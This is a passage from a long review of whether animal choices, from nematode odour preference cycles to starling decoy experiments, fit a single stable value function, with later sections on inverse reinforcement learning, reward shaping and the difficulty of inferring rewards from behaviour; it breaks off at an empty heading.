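Even if the food experiment had been much stricter, its result would be compatible with the odour cycle, partly for a mathematical reason. When there are only two goods, any set of purchases that violates GARP contains a pair that contradict each other directly. An experiment with two foods therefore can't find a cycle that needs three different things, however many menus it includes.

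The interaction between the odours supports the same conclusion. Both foods were on every menu in the food experiment, so if the smell of one altered the appeal of the other, it could do so every time. An experimenter who offered worms only diacetyl and trimethylthiazole, at the doses used for the cycle, would also have found a reliable preference for diacetyl. She would have discovered the cycle only after testing each of them against isoamyl alcohol.

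Katzen and colleagues point out that choices between pairs usually ignore amounts, so they can't show whether an animal follows the rule that more is better, which GARP requires. This is a fair criticism of transitivity as a test of utility maximisation. But it makes the odour cycle more of a problem for a fixed value function, which requires transitivity between pairs even if transitivity alone isn't enough to establish one.

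A stricter experiment would combine the two methods. Experimenters could offer each worm three foods, two at a time, and test it on several menus, with enough time between them for its hunger to return to the same level. If the foods released odours known to interact, a fixed value function would predict no cycle of preferences, while the shared-neuron account would predict where one should appear.

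On present evidence, no function that gives each odour a fixed value can fully explain worms' choices at some doses, because one well-tested cycle is enough to refute it. Such a function is still a useful approximation, since it correctly predicts which odour worms prefer in more than 85% of the pairs tested. The case is less certain for bees, jays and people. Their reported cycles follow the pattern that feature-by-feature comparison predicts, but few of the experiments both ran enough trials on each individual and used a test that could rule out changing rankings as the explanation.

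## Whether changes of state and expected futures explain the violations

A preference cycle counts against a stable value function only if nothing relevant changed between the choices. Defenders of a single value function argue that something often did. The animal may have been hungrier when offered one set of options than when offered another, or the options themselves may have changed what it could expect to eat later.

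### When hunger changes between choices

An experimenter can tell people what each option contains, but animals have to learn this by trying the options many times. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that this training can change an animal's state. Animals trained with a generous extra option have eaten more by the time they choose than animals trained with a meagre one.

They tested this on European starlings, which pecked coloured keys for food. Each key delivered a fixed amount after a fixed delay, and a 60-second pause followed every delivery.

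| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large focal option | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Small focal option | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Large decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The experiment tested how strongly starlings preferred the large focal option to the small one, and whether adding a decoy, an inferior third option, would change that preference. The ratio of food to delay strongly predicts what starlings choose, so the two focal options should be about equally attractive, and both should be more attractive than either decoy. But when the pause is counted as well as the delay, the large decoy provides four times as much food per minute as the small one.

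If starlings compare options directly, the large decoy should help the large focal option, which offers the same amount of food after half the wait. The small decoy should help the small focal option, which offers twice as much food after the same wait. To separate this effect from the effect of hunger, the experimenters used three conditions:

1. Ten birds chose between the focal options without any decoy. The experimenters gave them free food that matched what one decoy or the other would have supplied. The birds preferred the large focal option more strongly when they got less free food (p < 0.008).
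2. Six birds trained with the decoys themselves, first one and then the other, and nobody evened out the difference in food. They tended to prefer the large focal option more strongly with the small decoy, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).
3. Another six birds trained with the same decoys but got extra food that made their intake equal in the two treatments. Their preference did not differ detectably between the decoys (p = 0.677).

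The shift in the second condition was therefore in the direction that the hunger explanation predicts, and opposite to the one that direct comparison predicts. If hunger caused the shift, it should also grow over a session, because the difference in food eaten builds up. The preference for the large focal option did rise faster during sessions with the small decoy (p = 0.006). The birds with equalised intake showed no such difference (p = 0.32).

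The same data show how an experimenter could mistake an effect of hunger for a breach of regularity, in which adding an option makes an existing one more popular. In the second condition, birds took the small focal option more often from a menu of three that included the large decoy than from a menu of two in the sessions with the small decoy (p = 0.049). But the birds had eaten more in the sessions with the large decoy. When the experimenters compared menus of two and three within the same sessions, adding the decoy had no detectable effect.

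Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that a hungry bird loses more than a well-fed one by choosing the worse option. Suppose a bird's fitness equals the square root of its reserves. At 10 units of reserves, eating 5 more units instead of 2 adds 0.41 to its fitness. At 40 units, it adds only 0.23. If birds choose the worse option less often when the loss is larger, the hungrier bird will take the larger meal more consistently. The ranking of the two meals never changes, so a single function of food and reserves, plus some noise, fits both sets of choices.

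The evidence from the third condition is weaker than the two p-values suggest. The experimenters tested each group of six separately, and p-values of 0.06 in one group and 0.677 in the other don't show that the groups differed. A test on six birds could easily miss a modest effect of the decoys. The extra food also kept the birds that received it at or above the higher level of intake in both treatments. Well-fed birds had weaker preferences in the first condition, so any effect of the decoys may have been harder to see. The first condition is more convincing, since it shows that food alone can shift a preference, but none of the three conditions tested transitivity.

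#### Rereading earlier experiments

Schuck-Paim and colleagues use hunger to reinterpret two earlier reports of irrational choice. In one, two groups of gray jays each made 25 choices, the first group between one raisin and three, and the second between two single raisins. Both groups then had to choose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside, where a jay is presumably less safe. The second group took the three raisins more often. But each jay in the first group had already collected about 62 raisins, compared with only 25 for each jay in the second. Jays store food, so the second group may have needed the raisins more.

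In the other report, rufous hummingbirds preferred the better of two flower types more strongly when a third, poorer type was present. The original types scored 92.0 and 81.9 for net energy per second, and the third scored 59.5. If the birds made 20% of their visits to the third type and split the rest evenly, their average would fall from about 87 to about 81, so they might have been hungrier.

That is a drop of only about 6%, whereas the food supplied in the starlings' first condition differed by at least 20% between treatments. The hummingbirds would have to be much more sensitive to a shortfall than the starlings were. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger accounts for every reported inconsistency, and they recommend checking the time between feeding bouts and other details before deciding.

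#### Hunger and noise

Hunger can also make an animal follow an unchanged ranking more reliably. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets every pair from five foods, including banana, sweet potato and white bread. Each monkey chose from each pair twice when sated, twice when hungry and twice in between. Each monkey made these 60 choices over 30 days, so that the test itself would hardly change its hunger.

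Five foods make ten triplets. Each triplet contains three pairs, and each pair came up twice, so there are eight ways to take one choice from each pair. This gives 80 combinations per monkey and condition. A monkey choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of them.

| Condition | Combinations that form a cycle | Pairs in which the monkey chose each food once |
|---|---|---|
| Sated | 15.8% | 43.3% |
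| In between | 15.4% | 43.3% |
| Hungry | 5.4% | 30.0% |

The difference in cycles between conditions was significant (p = 0.039), while the difference in split choices was borderline. Yamada found no significant change in any monkey's preferences among the foods, but how reliably the monkeys took the food they generally preferred did change, especially when they liked one food much more than the other.

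These cycles don't come from changes in hunger between choices, because Yamada controlled hunger within each condition and the sated monkeys still produced them. Noise is a more likely cause. If a sated monkey loses little from a wrong choice, it may choose carelessly or sample foods for variety. A stable ranking with noisy choices fits the results well, but 20 choices per condition, two per pair, are too few to establish a stable ranking or to tell a noisy one from a weak cycle. A monkey's scores for the foods in one condition also correlated only moderately with its scores in another (0.40 to 0.53), so its preferences may really have changed. It is clearer that researchers who test only well-fed animals should expect to find more cycles.

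#### Hunger at the time of learning

An animal's choices can also depend on how hungry it was in the past. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* reviews experiments in which birds, insects and fish learned about one food source while hungry and another while well fed. When later offered both, the animals chose the one they had learned about while hungry, even if the other was equally profitable or, in some experiments, more profitable.

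No value function that depends only on the food and the animal's present hunger can fit this result. Two starlings could be equally hungry now and prefer opposite options because of how hungry they were last week. The result doesn't produce a cycle of preferences, though, since each bird can still have one learned value for each option.

Evolutionary simulations suggest why animals might learn in this way. Suppose conditions switch slowly between rich and poor, different foods are best in each, and an animal can't observe the conditions directly. Low reserves are then a sign that conditions are poor. An animal that gives more weight to what it learned when hungry will tend to choose correctly in poor conditions, where a wrong choice is especially dangerous.

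### When the menu predicts the future

Options can also be evidence about the world. A berry bush that is there today will probably be there tomorrow, so an animal may benefit from considering an option it doesn't currently intend to use. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that when options are likely to persist, the best strategy can be intransitive, because an unchosen option can act as insurance against a run of bad luck.

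For example, suppose a bird needs two meals within two days to survive, and can stay safely at home once it has eaten them. The same places are open to it on both days.

| Place | Meals in a day | Risk of being eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 2 or none, with equal chances | 0% |
| Orchard | 1 | 10% |
| Field | 2 | 15% |

The bird's best first choice depends on what it could do on the second day:

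| Menu | Best plan that starts with each place | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge and orchard | Hedge, then hedge again if it finds nothing: 75%. Orchard on both days: 81% | Orchard |
| Hedge and field | Hedge, then field if it finds nothing: 92.5%. Field, then home: 85% | Hedge |
| Orchard and field | Orchard on both days: 81%. Field, then home: 85% | Field |

The bird chooses the orchard over the hedge, the hedge over the field and the field over the orchard. It is equally hungry at each first choice, and each time it makes the choice that gives it the best chance of survival. The hedge is worth the risk when the field is the alternative, because a bird that finds nothing in the hedge can still get two meals in the field on the second day. The orchard would provide only one meal that day, which would be too few.

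When all three places are open, the bird again starts with the hedge. Adding the field to a choice between hedge and orchard therefore makes the bird switch from the orchard to the hedge, which violates regularity. Trimmer (2013) argues the same point in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, using models in which behaviour depends on the animal's state.

Both violations depend on the first day's options tending to remain available on the second. If the bird knew that all three places would be open on the second day, whatever it found on the first, it would rank the hedge first, the field second and the orchard third on every menu. Fawcett and colleagues argue more generally that one option affects another's value only if current options carry information about later ones. They criticise an earlier model in which inconsistent choosers outcompeted consistent ones even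 though current options carried no such information. That model didn't let animals respond to their own energy reserves, so it left out the best strategy.

#### A cycle without hunger or danger

The bird's second choice depended on whether it had eaten. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), McNamara, Trimmer and Houston removed this dependence on the animal's state. Their animal only maximises its rate of food gain, but its choices can still be intransitive because a current option may soon disappear or a better one may reappear. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result assumes that current options indicate which options are likely in the near future, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle (for example, to catch, open and eat) from the others.

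Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, give a simplified version with numbers:

| Food | Energy | Handling time | Energy per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

While the animal handles one item it can't take another. Foods A and C disappear soon after the first choice, whether or not the animal takes them. B stays available if it was there at the start, and no food that was absent at the start turns up later. Over 20 units of time, the animal's choices work out as follows:

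- Between A and B, it can eat A for 20 units of energy or eat B four times for 32, so it chooses B.
- Between B and C, it can eat B four times for 32, or eat C and then B twice for 34, so it chooses C.
- Between A and C, it can eat A for 20, or eat C for 18 and then find nothing, so it chooses A.

So the animal prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. When all three are available, it chooses C, because it can follow C with B twice. Adding B to a menu of A and C therefore switches its choice from A to C, even though it doesn't take B first. These choices don't depend on the period ending at 20. Over a longer period, the animal would keep eating B on any menu that included it and find nothing on the others, so the differences would stay the same.

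Changing how long the foods last shows where the cycle comes from:

| Foods that last | A or B | B or C | A or C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | A | Order A, C, B |
| Only B | B | C | A | Cycle |
| All | B | C | C | Order C, B, A |

If no food remains available after the choice, the animal gets one item and should take the one with the most energy. If every food remains available, it should take the one with the most energy per unit of time. The cycle appears when only some foods remain available, because total energy then matters on one menu and energy per unit of time on another.

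In these two orderly cases, a researcher who knows that an animal prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple can work out which it should prefer out of an orange and an apple, provided the researcher also knows how long the options last. The University of Bristol's statement therefore goes too far when it claims that nothing can be inferred about the third preference from the first two.

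This model also limits the earlier argument that selection should remove cycles. That argument assumed that each food has a fixed effect on fitness, but in this model the benefit of eating C depends on whether B will be there afterwards. Selection would therefore favour the cycle, though only weakly in this example. An animal that always ranked the foods C, B, A would choose worse only between A and C, where it would get 18 units instead of 20, and the benefit of a simpler brain might easily make up for that loss.

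#### Why both sides can claim the result

In these models the animal always maximises one fixed quantity, survival in one case and food in the other, yet no fixed scores for the options fit its choices. A critic can therefore cite the models as proof that selection favours preferences without a stable value, and a defender can cite them as proof that a single value explains a cycle. The two disagree about what the value function takes as its input, which is the options themselves for the critic and survival or food for the defender.

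Huneman and Martens side with the defender. They borrow a distinction between objects of choice and objects of preference from the economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura. The animal chooses among three foods, but its preferences concern four outcomes: C followed by two helpings of B (34 units), four helpings of B (32), A (20), and C followed by nothing (18). The animal can tell from the menu which of the two outcomes C will lead to. It always picks the best outcome available, and its ranking of the outcomes has no cycle.

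They draw a comparison with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, then decides to stay at home when the acquaintance also offers cocaine. She has learned something about her host from the second offer, and tea with such a host is a different option from the one she accepted, so her preference between tea and staying at home only seems to have reversed.

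The defender's redescription is legitimate here because B affects the value of C only through the food that B will supply, and anyone who knows the energies, handling times and rules of availability can predict every choice.

But under this redescription, a researcher can no longer learn what C is worth from one menu and use that number on another. If the animal's brain computes values at all, it would have to update the value of C when B appears. Theorists who think value arises from comparison would expect the same change. A recording of neurons that responded differently to C on the two menus therefore wouldn't distinguish a forecast about later meals from a direct comparison between C and B.

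Fawcett and colleagues describe the same distinction in terms of time. The axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, including the choice of a complete rule for what to do in every situation. An animal that follows the best such rule satisfies the axioms at that level, but its separate choices can still violate them. Experimenters see only the separate choices, so they can't tell whether a violation is evidence for or against a stable value unless they know which situations the rule is best for.

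### What would make these explanations testable

Like explanations based on set points, these require a researcher to measure or manipulate the animal's hunger or expectations independently of the choices that hunger or expectations are supposed to explain. The starling experiment meets this requirement for hunger. The experimenters controlled the food and used the ten birds without decoys to work out which way hunger shifts the preference, which gave them a definite prediction for the birds with decoys. The reinterpretation of the jays doesn't meet the requirement, because it infers the birds' needs from raisin counts after the fact.

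The direction matters because hunger doesn't always have the same effect. In some studies, hungrier animals favoured larger, later rewards, as the starlings did, while in others they favoured smaller, sooner ones. Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain that the best response depends on details of the task, such as the time between trials and the risk of starving. A theorist who can assume either effect can explain any shift in preference, so researchers first need to measure the effect of hunger in the same task.

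Expectations are harder to determine. In most laboratory tests of consistency, the options on one trial don't predict the options on the next. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that animals may nevertheless respond as if they did, because they follow rules that evolved in environments where options persist. If so, an animal whose choices form a cycle in the laboratory is using a rule that would have maximised its food in another environment but doesn't in the laboratory. The defender then has to identify that environment from evidence other than the cycle.

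Some biologists offer a related explanation, that a habit that looks irrational in the laboratory benefits an animal in the environments it usually meets. Huneman and Martens warn that because it is hard to list those environments and say how common each one is, a theorist can always choose a list that makes the habit beneficial. They recommend quantitative models and evidence to guard against this. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* describes apparently irrational choices as potential adaptations that improve fitness, but does so without such evidence. It leaves future studies to find out whether these biases occur in wild populations and how they affect fitness.

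#### Manipulating what an animal expects

Fawcett and colleagues propose exposing groups of animals to environments that change at different rates. The three foods in Huneman and Martens' example would allow a precise version of this test. One group of birds would learn that no food lasts beyond the first choice, a second that only B lasts, and a third that every food lasts. All three groups would then choose from the same pairs. If birds take the future into account, only the second group should have cyclic preferences. The first group should rank the foods A, C, B, and the third C, B, A. If birds instead compare foods one feature at a time, without regard to the future, all three groups should make the same choices.

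The experimenters would need many trials, because the gains are small. Choosing C over B adds 2 units to 32, and choosing A over C adds 2 to 18. They could make these gains larger by changing the amounts of food. If some species can't learn how long options last, researchers could instead let fruit flies or nematodes evolve for many generations under each regime. Fawcett and colleagues also predict that many such biases will be stronger in animals that rely on patchy, short-lived food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazers with a steady supply of grass.

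Simpler experiments have already manipulated expectations. Honeybees trained to expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a source when it supplies only 20% than bees that have had 20% all along. Both groups get the same solution, so its appeal depends on what they expected. The experimenters set that expectation before they measured the response. This is good evidence that expectations affect value, but not that they produce cycles.

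In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) varied when starlings learned whether they would get food. The birds chose between options that gave food with different probabilities after a delay. When the signal came just after the choice, they strongly preferred the option with the lower probability and so got less food. When it came just before the outcome, they did not show this preference. The birds could not use the information in either case.

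Early news is often useful in the wild. A predator that knows at once that its prey will escape can give up the chase and look for another, so it loses less time to a low success rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues calculate that the starlings' preferences would maximise their gains if they could use the signals in this way. The argument is stronger than most of its kind because the experimenters could switch the effect on and off by changing when the signal came. Still, the birds went on losing food in the actual task, so if they maximised a single value there, it wasn't the amount of food they got. The experiment also doesn't show that wild starlings save time as the calculation assumes.

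### Whether the explanations reach the worms

Neither explanation easily fits the odour cycle in worms. The worms had all gone without food for a similar time, and different worms mostly chose from different pairs. They approached smells without eating, so they couldn't have become fuller between choices, and any change in hunger would have to come from the odours themselves.

The models of future options don't apply directly either. They assume that the animal will choose again, and that its options differ in handling time or offer insurance. A paralysing agent held each worm at the first chemical it reached, so it couldn't choose again. As with the laboratory birds, a defender could reply that the worm was following a rule that evolved where it would have had further choices.

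A more promising suggestion is that a combination of odours gives a worm information that neither odour gives alone. Perhaps diacetyl and trimethylthiazole together indicate poorer food than diacetyl by itself. The interaction depends on a receptor in one pair of neurons, which is compatible with this suggestion because selection could have shaped those neurons to respond to useful combinations. But the interaction could equally be a side effect of using the same neurons to detect both odours.

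An explanation based on expectations would have to account for the rest of the cycle as well as the reversal with diacetyl. Iwanir and colleagues report that worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, even though trimethylthiazole was the less attractive of the two when each was tested alone. The explanation would also have to work at the doses used, which the experimenters selected because they produced a cycle.

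To test this, researchers could measure which odours occur together around the bacteria that wild worms eat, and how well worms grow on those bacteria. They could also raise worms for many generations in dishes where the combination of diacetyl and trimethylthiazole reliably marks the best food. If worms avoid trimethylthiazole when diacetyl is present because of what the combination predicts, the avoidance should weaken or disappear in these dishes.

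## Whether a value reconstructed from behaviour explains it

A field biologist often sees only where an animal goes and has to infer what it values from its movements. An animal that keeps returning to the same places can look as if it has cyclic preferences, even when one stable function explains all its behaviour.

### Loops in movement

Suppose each place has a fixed value, and an animal moves only to places with a higher value than the one it is in. It can never return to a place it has left, because it would have to move to a place with a lower value at some point. If there are finitely many places, it must eventually stop.

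*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* is an online essay about when goals describe behaviour better than procedures do. In a comment under it, a reader imagines an agent that always goes from state A to B, B to C, and C back to A. The reader infers that the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and concludes that no utility function fits it. This is correct for an agent that always moves to a state it values more, but an agent that maximises expected return can repeat such a cycle forever.

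For example, suppose an animal lives on a path with food at one end, water at the other, and a midpoint one step from each. Eating makes it need water, and drinking makes it need food. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the one it needs, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Its best plan is to walk back and forth. From the midpoint, it earns 1 on the next step and on every second step after that, so its expected return is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26. At either end, it has to walk to the midpoint first, so its expected return is 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.74. Its expected return alternates between these two values as it walks.

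Every second step lowers the animal's expected return, but the animal takes it because it collects a reward on the way. A move from one place to another therefore doesn't show that the animal prefers the second place. To find its preferences, we have to compare the moves open to it in the same state. When it is thirsty at the midpoint, going to the water is worth 5.26, while going to the food is worth 0.9 × 4.74, or about 4.26. It prefers the water every time it is in that state, so its preferences aren't circular, even though it moves in a loop.

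A function of place and need predicts every turn the animal makes, but no function of place alone does, because at the midpoint the animal turns towards the water on one visit and towards the food on the next. A reward for every arrival at either end would make shuttling one of the best plans, but going back and forth between the midpoint and the food would be just as good, so this reward doesn't predict the turns either.

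Some loops do limit what the reward can depend on. Suppose the agent that circles through A, B and C could also stay where it is. If its reward depended only on its current state, it would do at least as well by staying in the state with the highest reward. A researcher who sees it circle anyway has reason to look for another explanation, such as a changing need, places that run out of food, or a reward for movement itself.

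### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) suggests using it to find the reward that a natural system optimises. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell had already proposed it as a source of models of human and animal behaviour. The method has five steps:

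1. List the states, the actions available in each, and where each action leads.
2. Record which action the animal takes in each state.
3. Write the expected return from each state in terms of the unknown rewards, assuming that the animal continues to act in the same way.
4. Require that, in every state, the animal's action gives at least as much expected return as any other.
5. Choose one of the rewards that satisfy all these inequalities.

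If the reward depends only on the current state, it is the same for every action the animal could take there, so it cancels out when the actions are compared. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show that, for the animal's action to be optimal, it must then lead, on average, to states with at least as high an expected return as any other action would.

Suppose a mouse can be in its nest or at a pool. It always walks from the nest to the pool and then stays there. Each step in the nest brings a reward of n, and each step at the pool brings a reward of p. The expected return is p/(1 − γ) at the pool and n + γp/(1 − γ) in the nest, where γ is the discount factor. The return at the pool is at least as large as the return in the nest exactly when p ≥ n. All of the mouse's behaviour therefore gives only this one constraint on the rewards. Rewards of 1 for the pool and 0 for the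 nest satisfy it, but so do 100 and 99, or −1 and −5.

A reward of zero everywhere also fits, as it would fit any behaviour, because every plan then has the same expected return. Researchers therefore add a secondary objective to choose among the rewards, as the Indian Institute of Science lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains. One such objective is to make the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives 1 for the pool and −1 for the nest. The mouse's apparent dislike of its nest comes from the researcher's rule for choosing a reward.

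Many later methods assume that the animal chooses with some noise, and that the odds of taking one action over another grow exponentially with the gap in expected return. With a gap of 1, it takes the better of two actions 73% of the time. The frequency of each choice then indicates how large the gaps are. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits all behaviour, because it predicts random choices, but other ambiguities remain.

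#### Different rewards, same behaviour

In 1999 Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada described a form of reward shaping that changes rewards without changing which plan is best. It assigns each state any number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount factor. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state). Every plan from a given state therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the best plan stays the same.

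For the animal that shuttles between food and water, let Φ be 5 at the midpoint and 0 at both ends.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the midpoint to what it needs | 1 | −4 |
| From the midpoint to the other end | 0 | −5 |
| From either end to the midpoint | 0 | 4.5 |

The correct turn at the midpoint is worth exactly 1 more than the wrong one under both sets of rewards, so even the animal's mistakes would be equally frequent under both. Yet a researcher who recovered the shaped rewards might conclude that the animal loves the midpoint and hates both food and water.

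Theories of animal motivation can assume different rewards but predict the same behaviour. With discounting, Keramati and Gutkin's reward for a fall in drive leads to the same behaviour as a penalty proportional to the drive after each step. If the discount rate is the same in both cases, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an animal finds improvement rewarding or its current shortage unpleasant, though brain recordings might help us tell.

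More varied tests can remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose a pool and a heap of seeds are the only rewarding places, and the mouse goes to the pool even when it is five steps further away. With γ at 0.9, a delay of five steps reduces a reward to 59% of its value, so the pool must be worth at least 1.7 times as much as the seeds. This inference assumes that reward depends only on place. If rewards may also depend on the move, shaping can change them without changing behaviour in any maze.

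#### Bad planning or unusual values

So far we have assumed that the animal is good at getting what it values, apart from some noise. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is much worse. The starlings that preferred early news to a higher chance of food might value the news itself, or they might value food and choose badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into actions. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Even knowing what an agent would do in every state therefore leaves every reward possible.

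One might hope to rule out the strange combinations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Three odd combinations turn out to be among the simplest that fit:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does
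- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent in fact does

Any combination of reward and planner that fits the behaviour can reproduce it, so the combination's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each of these three combinations needs only that shortest program and a few extra lines. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner do the opposite also adds very little. A mouse that likes water and plans well is therefore about as simple to describe as one that hates water and always does what is worst for it.

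Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person's values and errors would be more complicated than the odd combinations, because it would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that inferring a reward requires assumptions about rewards or planning that observing behaviour can't supply.

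This is a serious problem for anyone who infers an animal's values from its behaviour alone, but biologists have other evidence. A mouse that gets no water dies, so selection would quickly remove mice that hated water unless they also planned perversely and sought out what they hated. The physiology of thirst makes that combination very unlikely. Biologists lack comparable evidence about whether starlings value news for its own sake, so both accounts of their behaviour remain possible.

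### Whether a value function can fit anything

Critics of utility functions often object that if every pattern of behaviour maximises some function, saying that an animal maximises one is uninformative. As the example of the looping bird showed, any behaviour can count as maximising if the function scores whole histories. The debate under the essay on goals and procedures covers the two versions of this trick.

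Suppose a researcher sees the circling agent visit A, B, C and A. A function that gives this history the highest score fits perfectly, but doesn't determine whether the agent will go to B next. The essay's author replies that the function could score how well each history follows the rule "from A to B, from B to C, from C to A". That function does predict B, but only because it contains the rule, which is enough to predict B without a value function.

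A common example in such debates is a woman who repeatedly drives from San Jose to San Francisco, then to Oakland, and back to San Jose. In each city, she prefers to go on to the next. A value function that takes her current city as an input easily fits her behaviour, as does one that rewards each trip, if she enjoys driving. She never chooses differently between the same options in the same state, so only her movement is circular, not her preferences.

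A person would have a preference cycle if, whenever she was in San Jose, she preferred going to San Francisco to staying, staying to going to Oakland, and going to Oakland to going to San Francisco. A value function could fit even those choices if it took the set of available options as an input. But ten options form 1,013 sets of two or more, and each set would need its own entry, whereas a fixed value function needs only ten scores.

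Wentworth gave a good reply to the claim that everything has a utility function. Once we fix the set of states, the absence of cycles is a major constraint on behaviour, just as zero net gain around every closed path is for a vector field. This answers the claim if the researcher fixes the states before looking at the choices.

The strength of the constraint also depends on the data. Suppose an animal in any of ten places can stay or go to any of the others, and always does the same thing in the same place. About 24% of the 10 billion possible rules for its movements never take it in a loop, so they fit an animal that only moves to places with a higher fixed value. If the animal instead chooses between every pair of ten foods, only about one in ten million possible patterns of choice fits a ranking. Experiments that offer pairs are therefore a much harder test of a fixed value than observations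 of where an animal goes.

### Tests that could separate the positions

Each position on value makes predictions that can fail if the researcher commits to the details in advance.

| Position | What the researcher measures first | What the theory should then predict |
|---|---|---|
| One value | Choices between some pairs of options | Choices between new pairs and from larger menus |
| Value made by comparison | The response to differences in each feature | Which new menus produce cycles, and in which direction |
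| Several separate objectives | The trade-offs and limits for each need | Choices that no single function of the same inputs fits |
| Regulation of internal needs | Internal variables and their set points | How choices change when an experimenter alters one variable |

Suppose a bird picks worms three times as often as seeds when offered both, and seeds twice as often as berries. If its values are fixed and the odds of picking one food over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values, it should pick worms six times as often as berries, or 86% of the time. An experimenter can test this prediction by offering worms with berries for the first time. A theory that needs a new number for each new pair can only fit the result afterwards.

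#### Counting bits

Another test is whether the value function shortens the description of the behaviour. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so listing which food a bird chooses from each of the 45 possible pairs of ten foods takes 45 bits. If the choices follow a ranking, we can state the ranking instead, which takes 22 bits. A function that gives every food the same score takes almost no space to state, but it doesn't narrow down the bird's choices, so we still need 45 bits to list them.

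*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a general version of this test. It adds the length of the simplest suitable utility function to the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from everything else that would maximise that function. It then compares the total with the length of a direct description of the behaviour. A goal doesn't shorten the description of a pocket calculator, because the goal would be to give the same answers that the calculator gives. The essay suggests that goals describe people only slightly better than a list of evolved habits does.

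This method can also deal with exceptions. In Iwanir and colleagues' survey of worms, one number for each of 28 options predicted more than 85% of 378 preferences. A ranking of 28 options takes 98 bits. If it is wrong about 56 pairs, identifying them takes about another 233 bits, or roughly 4 bits each. The total of 331 bits is about 12% less than the 378 needed to list every preference. A rule about which odours interfere with one another would be worth adding if it took fewer bits to state than the exceptions it explained. Some of the 56 could be noise, though, which no such rule should explain.

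The shortest description of an agent's choices doesn't always use a fixed value. The short rule "take the patch that is better on more features" stays the same length however many patches there are, provided that the researcher has measured their features. It can describe cyclic preferences in far fewer bits than a ranking with a long list of exceptions.

The result also depends on whether we count the length of the planner, which turns a goal into actions. The essay leaves it out, but Armstrong and Mindermann include it, and on their measure a sensible goal with a good planner is no shorter than a degenerate combination of the two. A reasonable compromise is to specify one planner in advance and use it for many animals and tasks. The planner's length then matters little, and a goal saves bits only if it helps to describe behaviour across those tasks.

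### Rewards that change over time

Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to test whether a fixed reward can explain the paths of real mice. Their main data come from an experiment that Matthew Rosenberg and three colleagues published in 2021. Mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. Ten were thirsty and could drink at one of the end nodes, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten were not thirsty and had no water port.

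*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) models the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of a few maps, each of which gives every node a fixed reward. The weights drift slowly over time. With two maps, the model needs 294 numbers to cover 20 seconds, compared with 2,540 if each node had a separate reward at each second.

They fitted the model to 160 paths from the thirsty mice and tested it on another 40. One map gave a high reward to the water port and the other to the home node, where the mice entered. The water port was more rewarding at first, but home overtook it after about six seconds. For the mice without a water port, the model found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded leaving home. In both groups, the model predicted the held-out paths much better than two models with fixed rewards.

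The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Ashwood and colleagues also used the held-out paths to choose settings such as the number of maps. They first selected paths with similar shapes and timing, so time since entering the maze could stand in for thirst. The method also needs over a hundred paths.

The fixed-reward models also had no information about thirst. As with the animal on the path between food and water, a function of place alone can't predict when a mouse that goes to drink will turn back for home, but a function of place and thirst might. The study is good evidence against a fixed reward for each place, but hardly any against a stable function that includes the mouse's needs.

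#### Switching between rewards

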